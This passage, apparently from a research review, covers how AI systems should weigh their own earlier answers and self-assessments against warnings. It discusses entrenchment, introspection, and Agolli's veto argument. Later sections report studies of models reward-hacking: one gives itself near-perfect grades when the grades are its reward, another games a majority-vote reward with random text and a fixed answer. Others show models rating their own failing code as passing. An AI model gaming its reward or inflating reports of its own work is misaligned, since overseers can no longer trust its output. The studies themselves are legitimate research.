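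On forecasts, more entrenched setups tended to be less accurate, with Brier scores getting worse as the slope moved further from zero. For step-by-step forecasts with a slope near zero, the score was slightly better than the 0.25 a model would get by always answering 0.5. At a slope of 0.04, it was worse than 0.25. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show this link for paper predictions, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy. Even for forecasts, the comparison is between setups, which may differ in other ways that affect accuracy.

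These results count against Reflection for the models tested. Briggs's Distorted Reflection would suit them better, but the right correction depends on how often such claims are true, which the slope doesn't measure. The models are also old, and He and colleagues did not systematically study models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. The only such model they tested, DeepSeek R1, was significantly less entrenched than the others.

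### Learning from new results

Akke and colleagues found the opposite pattern in newer models that received fresh evidence. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of chemical and biological experiments over ten rounds and saw the results after each round. A judge read the models' reasoning and estimated their credence that each ingredient belonged to the best combination. The researchers also inferred these credences from the experiments the models chose, and the two measures correlated at 0.76.

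Besides the slope, they used a measure from the economists Augenblick and Rabin, which compares how far credences move with how much uncertainty disappears. For a single claim, movement is the squared change in credence, and uncertainty is $b(1-b)$. If an agent's expected later credence $b'$ equals its present credence $b$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[(b'-b)^2] = \mathbb{E}[b'^2] - b^2 = b(1-b) - \mathbb{E}[b'(1-b')],$$

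so on average the movement equals the fall in uncertainty. The crash test from earlier takes the system's credence from 0.5 to 0.75 with probability 0.4 and to 1/3 with probability 0.6. The average movement is 0.042, and average uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.208. A credence that goes from 0.5 to 0.6 and back again has moved by 0.02 in total without reducing uncertainty at all. Noise in the readings creates false movement of the same kind, and Akke and colleagues corrected for this too.

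After these corrections, the slope was negative and movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty at every step. Both results held whether the models saw the real chemical names, generic labels, or a version of the task disguised as one about cars, animals and trees. The first update was about three times as large as later ones.

Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to data, but a negative slope could also mean that the models started out overconfident and the data corrected them. The large first update fits this explanation, and so does the overconfidence Akke and colleagues found in the estimated credences, though they couldn't tell whether it came from the models or the judge. Their results don't contradict those of He and colleagues, because a model could become too attached to an opinion while reasoning alone and still give too much weight to new data. An assessor who pooled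 both situations might find a slope near zero and miss both problems.

### Predictions from a model's own samples

A third version of the test, from Falck, Wang and Holmes's *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), has the model generate its own "evidence". Suppose the model has seen the results of 50 runs of a program and gives the next run a 0.2 chance of crashing. It then invents the results of 20 more runs, each drawn from its own predictions, and predicts the run after those. Any one invented sequence may change its prediction, but its average prediction over many sequences should still be 0.2, because invented results contain no information about the program. Falck and colleagues call a change in this average an "introspective hallucination".

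This version avoids the problem of the overcautious Bayesian. It averages over the model's own predictions, so the model can't fail just because its starting credence was wrong about the world. Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple artificial tasks. The property held for short invented sequences, but in some settings the predictions drifted over longer ones. They concluded that the models' in-context learning is not Bayesian.

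Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the idea to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, to answer the same question repeatedly, and calculated the exact probability of each option after every answer. The only new text in the context was the model's own answers. On average, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, nearly the reverse of the pattern in the artificial tasks.

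Kim and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to ask the question several times in separate contexts and put those "seed" answers in the prompt before the model starts repeating itself. The other is to fine-tune the model so that its early probabilities match its later ones. Each reduced the drift, and the two together reduced it most. The table gives their results for Llama on a set of commonsense questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

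| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50% | 0.127 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78% | 0.197 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77% | 0.067 |
| One ordinary answer | 78% | 0.107 |

Without seeds, the probabilities settled, but the model was right only half the time, far less often than when it answered once. Seeds restored its accuracy but made its calibration worse than before. Kim and colleagues therefore say that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but does not guarantee calibration.

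The sampling test also misses the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described. Suppose a system gives "fault" a probability of 0.8, draws an answer at random from that distribution, and then treats the answer as conclusive. Its credence rises to 1 with probability 0.8 and falls to 0 with probability 0.2, for an average of 0.8. The system therefore passes the test, even though it treated a random draw as proof. An assessor can test for this by showing the model its answer while the code is still in context and measuring every change in credence, including changes that cancel out on average.

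### Showing a model its own answer

In the experiment on city latitudes, Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma 3 12B's final confidence in its first choice with that of an ideal Bayesian. When they gave the model no advice, the average difference was 0.001 if they hid its first answer, but the model was overconfident by 0.21 if they showed it. Since only the display had changed, this looks like double counting.

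They checked several other explanations. To test whether the model was simply copying its first answer, they gave it an easier task, choosing which of two numbers was even, and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. It abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so it was still using the question. To test whether the model gave more weight to text in its context than to facts from its training, they invented cities and put all their latitudes in the context. The model still changed its answer less often when it could see its first answer (17% of trials) than when it couldn't (33%), although the latitudes should have made that first answer irrelevant.

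The effect disappeared when they told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed its answer in 33% of trials, compared with 31% when the answer was hidden. The evidence justifies nearly the reverse, because another model's answer could contain information that Gemma lacked, while Gemma's own answer to a question it could still read added very little.

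Contrary advice had too much influence. When the first answer was hidden, advice against it changed the model's confidence by 2.58 times as much as it would change an ideal Bayesian's, while supporting advice had only 1.1 times the ideal effect. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer, and an advisor that is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.63.$$

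A change 2.58 times as large would take it to about 0.37, and the model would switch answers. Gemma responded even to advice it had been told was no better than chance. When that advice disagreed with a first answer that was hidden from it, Gemma switched more than half the time if its initial confidence was below 0.77.

Like the drift that He and colleagues found, the 0.21 rise is a reason to use Distorted Reflection instead of Reflection. The response to advice is a failure of deference to someone else, because the model treats a disagreeing advisor as more reliable than the advisor's stated accuracy warrants. An assessor therefore can't assume that a model that sticks to its own answers will also resist other people's. Kumaran and colleagues found both tendencies in GPT-4o as well.

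### Showing a model its own mistakes

Earlier outputs can also affect how well a model reasons. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They then replaced the record of the model's earlier answers with one containing a chosen proportion of errors, and measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

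The higher the proportion of errors in the record, the less accurate the models were. This was true even of large models such as Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, which had nearly perfect accuracy on turn 100 when every earlier answer was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text tends to continue a series of mistakes with another mistake.

A record full of errors is good evidence that a system has been unreliable, so the system should trust its earlier answers less and check its next one more carefully. Instead, the models made more mistakes. Distorted Reflection fits this case better than Elga's guru rule, because the later self has all the information it needs but its judgment has gotten worse. Total Trust would also be a mistake if the system can hand the next step to a fresh copy that hasn't seen the errors and expects that copy to do better.

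Qwen3's "thinking" versions, which reason at length before each answer, didn't have this problem. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This could be because reinforcement learning trained them to solve the task rather than continue the text, or because each turn started without the reasoning from previous turns and the new reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers. For models that don't reason this way, removing the earlier turns reduced the problem, while telling them to check their own answers didn't fully solve it.

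Akke and colleagues found that removing history can change a newer model's choices too. Their models kept proposing experiments similar to ones already in the context, even when their output stated an intention to explore. The models explored much more when they no longer saw the table of past results and could instead consult a statistical tool that still had all the data. A system that clears its context without saving the evidence elsewhere would lose its correct work as well as its mistakes.

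## Responding when an answer and the system's assessment of it disagree

Suppose the system has answered "fault, 0.8", and an evaluator with an excellent record warns, without pointing to a mistake, that readings like this one are usually defective. In its self-assessment, the system accepts the warning and judges its reasoning unsound, but it still answers "fault". The warning is higher-order evidence about how well the system read the code. Philosophers use the term epistemic akrasia for believing something while also believing that one's evidence doesn't justify it.

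### Which of the two should change

Agolli distinguishes three positions on such conflicts. Richard Feldman, David Christensen and Sophie Horowitz think the system should revise its belief. On their view, once the system accepts the warning, the code no longer justifies its answer, even if it read the code correctly. The strongest argument for this view is that a system that kept its answer while accepting the warning could infer that its evidence must be misleading on this occasion. It could dismiss any warning this way by appealing to the conclusion in doubt, which is a form of bootstrapping.

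Michael Titelbaum thinks a system should revise its self-assessment when the warning is misleading. He holds that nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires, so if the code does support "fault", the mistake is in the self-assessment. Like Sliwa and Horowitz's proposal, this advice is hard to follow for a system that doesn't know whether it read the code correctly.

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Weatherson think that neither the answer nor the self-assessment has to change, since the code can justify the answer while the warning justifies the doubt. Dorst objects that such views make disagreement too easy to ignore. Suppose a system is 70% confident that "there is a fault, and I ought to be less than 70% confident that there is". A colleague with the same evidence then convinces it that it ought to be less than 70% confident of a fault. The system has no reason to change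 its mind, because it already expected there to be a fault if its confidence ought to be lower. Total Trust rules out such a state, but it doesn't settle whether the system should revise its answer or its self-assessment.

### The argument for always deferring

A developer can build the first position into a system as a rule, which Agolli calls the veto, that withdraws every conclusion the self-assessment rejects. One defense of the veto doesn't depend on what rationality requires. If the system can't tell which rejections are misleading, it can only keep all the rejected conclusions or withdraw them all, and withdrawing them all does better when most rejections are right.

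Lasonen-Aarnio uses a similar argument to criticize people who ignore credible warnings, even though she thinks their beliefs may remain justified. Giving up a belief only when the warning is accurate would be better still, but she doubts people can normally do this. For example, climbers who double-checked their equipment only when they had made a mistake would have to respond to mistakes they hadn't noticed.

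Agolli replies that an AI system might have this kind of sensitivity. An internal signal could reflect whether its reasoning was sound and influence which conclusions it keeps, while its self-assessment cannot access that signal or its track record. Agolli calls such a system dissociated. Reasoning is sound here if it makes competent use of the information it started from, even if that information was misleading.

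### A thousand warned conclusions

Agolli's example has 1,000 conclusions, each of which triggered a warning. The warnings are right nine times in ten, so 900 conclusions came from defective reasoning and 100 from sound reasoning. Keeping a sound conclusion earns one point, keeping a defective one loses one point, and withdrawing either scores nothing. The internal signal is present for 95 of the 100 sound conclusions and 45 of the 900 defective ones. The system can choose among three main policies.

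- If it withdraws everything, it scores 0.
- If it keeps everything, it scores 100 − 900 = −800.
- If it keeps only the conclusions with the signal, it scores 95 − 45 = +50.

The self-assessment can't use the signal, but it has some information of its own, such as the result of a fallible check on one reasoning step. The table shows how the two sources combine.

| Internal signal | Self-assessment's check | Sound | Defective | Share sound |
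|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favorable | 38 | 1 | 97% |
| Present | Not favorable | 57 | 44 | 56% |
| Absent | Favorable | 2 | 19 | 10% |
| Absent | Not favorable | 3 | 836 | 0.4% |

When the check is favorable, 40 of 60 conclusions are sound, so the self-assessment approves them. When the check is unfavorable, only 60 of 940 are sound, so the self-assessment rejects them. It is therefore right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions: 40 sound ones it approves and 880 unsound ones it rejects. But the system keeps 101 of the rejected conclusions, and 57 of those are sound. Giving the self-assessment a veto would discard all 101 and lower the score from 50 to 37.

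The self-assessment does much worse on these 101 because they are only cases where it disagrees with the answer. Of its 920 correct verdicts, 836 are in the bottom row, where the system has already dropped the conclusion and a veto changes nothing. The veto matters only when the signal is present, and the signal is 19 times as likely when the reasoning was sound. Before taking the signal into account, the odds that a rejected conclusion is sound are 60 to 880. Multiplying by 19 gives 57 to 44.

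The figure of 920 is also less impressive than it sounds, because a self-assessment that rejected every conclusion would be right 900 times. The system's own choices of what to keep are right 950 times, so an assessor who measured both processes would already have some reason to doubt the veto. The assessor still needs to look at the disputed conclusions separately, because the overall comparison includes the third row, which a veto doesn't affect.

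### What the example assumes

Agolli chose these numbers to show that such a system is possible, and small changes to them can reverse the result. Suppose keeping a defective conclusion loses two points instead of one. Following the signal then scores 95 − 90 = 5, and adding the veto raises the score to 38 − 2 = 36. Adding the veto is better whenever keeping a defective conclusion loses more than 57/44, or about 1.3, times as many points as keeping a sound one earns. Even with equal weights, following the signal beats withdrawing everything only if the signal is more than nine times as likely to occur with sound reasoning as with defective reasoning.

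The same conflict can arise when a system's self-assessment is right. In another of Agolli's cases, an auditing agent concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries share an identifier, although identifiers in the ledger aren't unique. Its self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps it anyway. To show that you can't tell from the conflict alone which side is wrong, Agolli compares two groups of 1,000 warned conclusions, each containing 100 sound ones. In each group, the system keeps 140 conclusions that its self-assessment rejects. Of those 140, 95 are sound in the first group and 45 in the second. The veto lowers the first group's score from +50 to 0 and raises the second's from −50 to 0.

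The opposite rule, which Agolli calls the echo, makes the self-assessment approve whatever answer the system keeps. This would correct more verdicts than it spoiled in the first group and do the reverse in the second. Training a system to make its answers and self-assessments agree has the same problem, because the training can change either one to make them match.

Under the Comparative Authority principle that Agolli proposes, a negative self-assessment is a reason to scrutinize a conclusion, but it should force withdrawal only if there is evidence that withdrawing on this basis would help the system tell sound from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. Reliable information that already guides which conclusions the system keeps should also be able to correct the self-assessment. In the example, a self-assessment with access to the signal would judge each of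 the 140 kept conclusions more likely sound than not, which would remove the conflict. The self-assessment should still keep its own check, which separates the conclusions that are 97% likely to be sound from those that are only 56% likely.

### Information that models contain but don't report

The classifier described earlier, which detected a model's errors better than the model's own verdicts did, comes from *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024). On trivia questions, the classifier scored 0.85 for Mistral 7B, while the model's own verdicts scored 0.74. The gap was much larger on other tasks. On mathematics problems, the classifier scored 0.92 for Mistral and 0.95 for Llama 3 8B, while the models' own verdicts scored about 0.6. On a test involving gender stereotypes, Mistral's own verdicts scored below 0.5, which is worse than chance.

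The signal in Agolli's example would score 0.95 on this scale, as high as the best of these results. A weaker signal could still help a little. With a score of 0.85, the system could gain about 11 points by keeping only the 34 or so conclusions with the strongest signal, assuming signal strength followed two bell curves of equal width, one for sound conclusions and one for defective ones.

However, the classifiers learned from examples labeled right or wrong, an advantage the models didn't have when judging their own answers. The classifiers also detected whether answers were correct, whereas Agolli's argument requires a signal of whether the reasoning was sound. A system can reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning, and a signal that tracked only truth would support keeping that conclusion.

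The signal must also influence what the system does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured models' confidence on multiple-choice questions, then let them decline to answer and altered their internal activations. Agolli cites this as causal evidence that internal representations of confidence drive decisions to abstain. By contrast, Wang and colleagues (2026), whom Agolli also cites, found that the confidence that models state in words does not guide those decisions, even when wrong answers carry heavy penalties. Together, these results seem to show that what guides a model's behavior is separate from what it reports. But as Agolli acknowledges, neither these studies nor any others have established that a model can resist a misleading warning for good reasons that its self-assessment can't access.

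### How well models can examine themselves

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) planted concepts in the internal activations of several Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In a test closer to judging one's own answer, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's reply. The model later said the word was an accident, but it accepted the word as intended if Lindsey had also planted the concept of bread in its activations from before the reply. This suggests that the model used its earlier internal states as well as the text to judge whether it had produced the word.

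Some models may be able to detect more than they normally report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model usually denied having a planted concept even when its internal states showed clear traces of one. Giving it a document that argued AI introspection is possible raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that adding a single trained vector to a model's activations raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in training. If such methods also work for signs of unsound reasoning, developers could use them to give self-assessments more of the information they lack.

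Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, show how much the gap between what a classifier can detect in a model and what the model reports can depend on the experiment. They disturbed a model's activations while it read one of nine sentences, then asked it which one. Early in training, a classifier identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model was at chance. After basic training, the classifier was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. But when they introduced the disturbance six layers later, the same trained model was right only 37.7% of the time. A low score in one setting therefore doesn't show that a model generally lacks access to its internal states.

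High scores are also hard to interpret. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) compared planted concepts with prompts that pushed a model towards a concept without touching its activations. Four open models often mistook the prompts for planted concepts, even when the instructions explained the difference. The models may have been detecting that something was unusual rather than monitoring their internal states. Detecting unusual states could still help with self-assessment, but it would miss an error the system makes all the time.

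In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behavior better than another model can. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions such as whether its reply to a prompt would be an even number. Llama predicted its own replies 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did after training on the same information about Llama. The method worked only on simple tasks and failed when predictions involved long outputs, such as stories.

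Later results conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect an answer, and found that each model predicted the other's behavior as accurately as the other predicted its own. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer was more useful for predicting its behavior than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that models can have special access to facts about themselves on certain tasks under favorable conditions, but not reliably. A developer who wants to let a model's self-assessment override its answers therefore has to test that assessment on the kind of reasoning it will judge.

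### Rewarding a system for its own grades

Developers might hope to improve a system's self-assessment by using it in training. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had two small models perform tasks and grade their own work. In one version of the training, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but an external measure of quality determined the reward.

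When the grade was the reward, Llama 3.1 8B learned to give its own summaries nearly perfect grades, but their measured quality was only about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under ordinary training. The average gap between grade and quality on summaries was about 0.92, and about 0.55 when the grades didn't affect the reward. The 0.55 gap probably overstates the models' overconfidence, because the quality measure counts words shared with a reference summary, and even a good summary scores well below 1. The difference between the two gaps is better evidence of the reward's effect. Mistral 7B also overrated itself but still got 75% of its arithmetic problems right, so inflated grades didn't always come with bad work.

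*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model by rewarding agreement between its own answers. The model answered each mathematics problem 32 times and got a reward for every answer that matched the most common one. On two of three sets of training problems, this worked about as well as training with the correct answers. On the third, accuracy peaked after roughly 400–600 steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to produce nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. Its 32 answers then agreed almost perfectly, so its reward was close to the maximum.

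This training worked even though a majority vote can't add information about a problem that the model always gets wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain that each training step combines many problems. A problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it, so a wrong label does little harm unless errors on many problems push the model in the same direction. Training kept its overall direction when 30% of the correct labels were reversed at random, but not when the same share was reversed by a common rule that targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones.

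This fits what Shafayat and colleagues saw. Scattered errors can cancel out early in training, but giving every problem the same final answer is an error common to all of them. Even in the runs that Wilson and colleagues studied, training with correct answers ended ahead. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that prolonged training on majority votes failed for every model it tested except one specialized in mathematics. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping early and using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when, so the developer still needs some evidence from outside the system.

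### Grading one's own failures

A system can be biased when it assesses its own work, even if nobody rewards it for high grades. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked twelve models to judge whether programs would pass particular tests, then compared the verdicts with the real results. When a program failed a test, eight of the models were significantly more likely to judge that it would pass if the program was their own than if an unrelated model had written it. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own programs, although it was also the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct. As in Agolli's example, high overall accuracy didn't show how well the judge did on the cases where its verdict mattered most. On a separate test of instruction-following, a majority vote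 of five models from different families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

These errors can occur without favoritism, because a model that misunderstands a problem will often write a bad answer and then fail to see what is wrong with it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation by replacing a judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On average, the explanation accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in the earlier experiments they repeated. In one reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average 35% probability of being better than a correct alternative, but only 6.5 percentage points of that depended on the answer being its own.

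If a model tends to approve its own wrong answers, its approval is weak evidence whatever the cause. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, since hiding who wrote an answer might reduce favoritism but wouldn't help a model that can't solve the problem.

### Withdraw, keep, check or qualify

Withdrawing a disputed answer makes sense if such answers are usually wrong, or if acting on a wrong answer would do much more harm than losing a right one. To find out how often they are wrong, a developer needs a sample of disputed answers that someone has independently checked, and the sample may have to be large. With 101 disputed conclusions, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so Agolli's 56% would be hard to distinguish from an even split.

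When an answer and the system's assessment of it disagree, keeping the answer makes sense if whatever the system uses to choose between them has a good record in such cases. The system should store the objection with the answer so that it doesn't later treat the answer as established.

Checking is often better than either. Agolli extends the example to a system that reports its conclusions to other investigators. A sound report earns a point, a defective one loses a point, and each check deducts 0.2 points and always gives the right result. Reporting the 101 disputed conclusions unchecked would earn 57 − 44 = 13 points, while checking them first would earn 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. For the 39 kept conclusions that the self-assessment approves, checking would reduce the score from 37 to 30.2. More generally, if a conclusion has probability $q$ of being sound, an unchecked report scores $2q - 1$ on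 average and a checked one scores $q - 0.2$. Checking is therefore best when $q$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. A self-assessment can be useful for choosing what to check even if it shouldn't be used to withdraw conclusions.

The check has to examine the disputed step or bring in new evidence, because a second look by the same model may make the answer worse. Agolli cites Huang and colleagues (2024), who found that models reviewing their answers without outside feedback changed right answers to wrong ones more often than they corrected wrong ones.

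If no check is available in time, the system can qualify its report and postpone any action that it can't undo. A system that states probabilities can revise the number in "fault, 0.8" instead of keeping or withdrawing the report. In Agolli's example, if the conclusions are true exactly when the reasoning is sound, the record supports a probability, when the internal signal is present, of 0.97 if the self-assessment is favorable and 0.56 if it is unfavorable. In the unfavorable case, the system could report a fault at 0.56 and add that its review did not support the reasoning.
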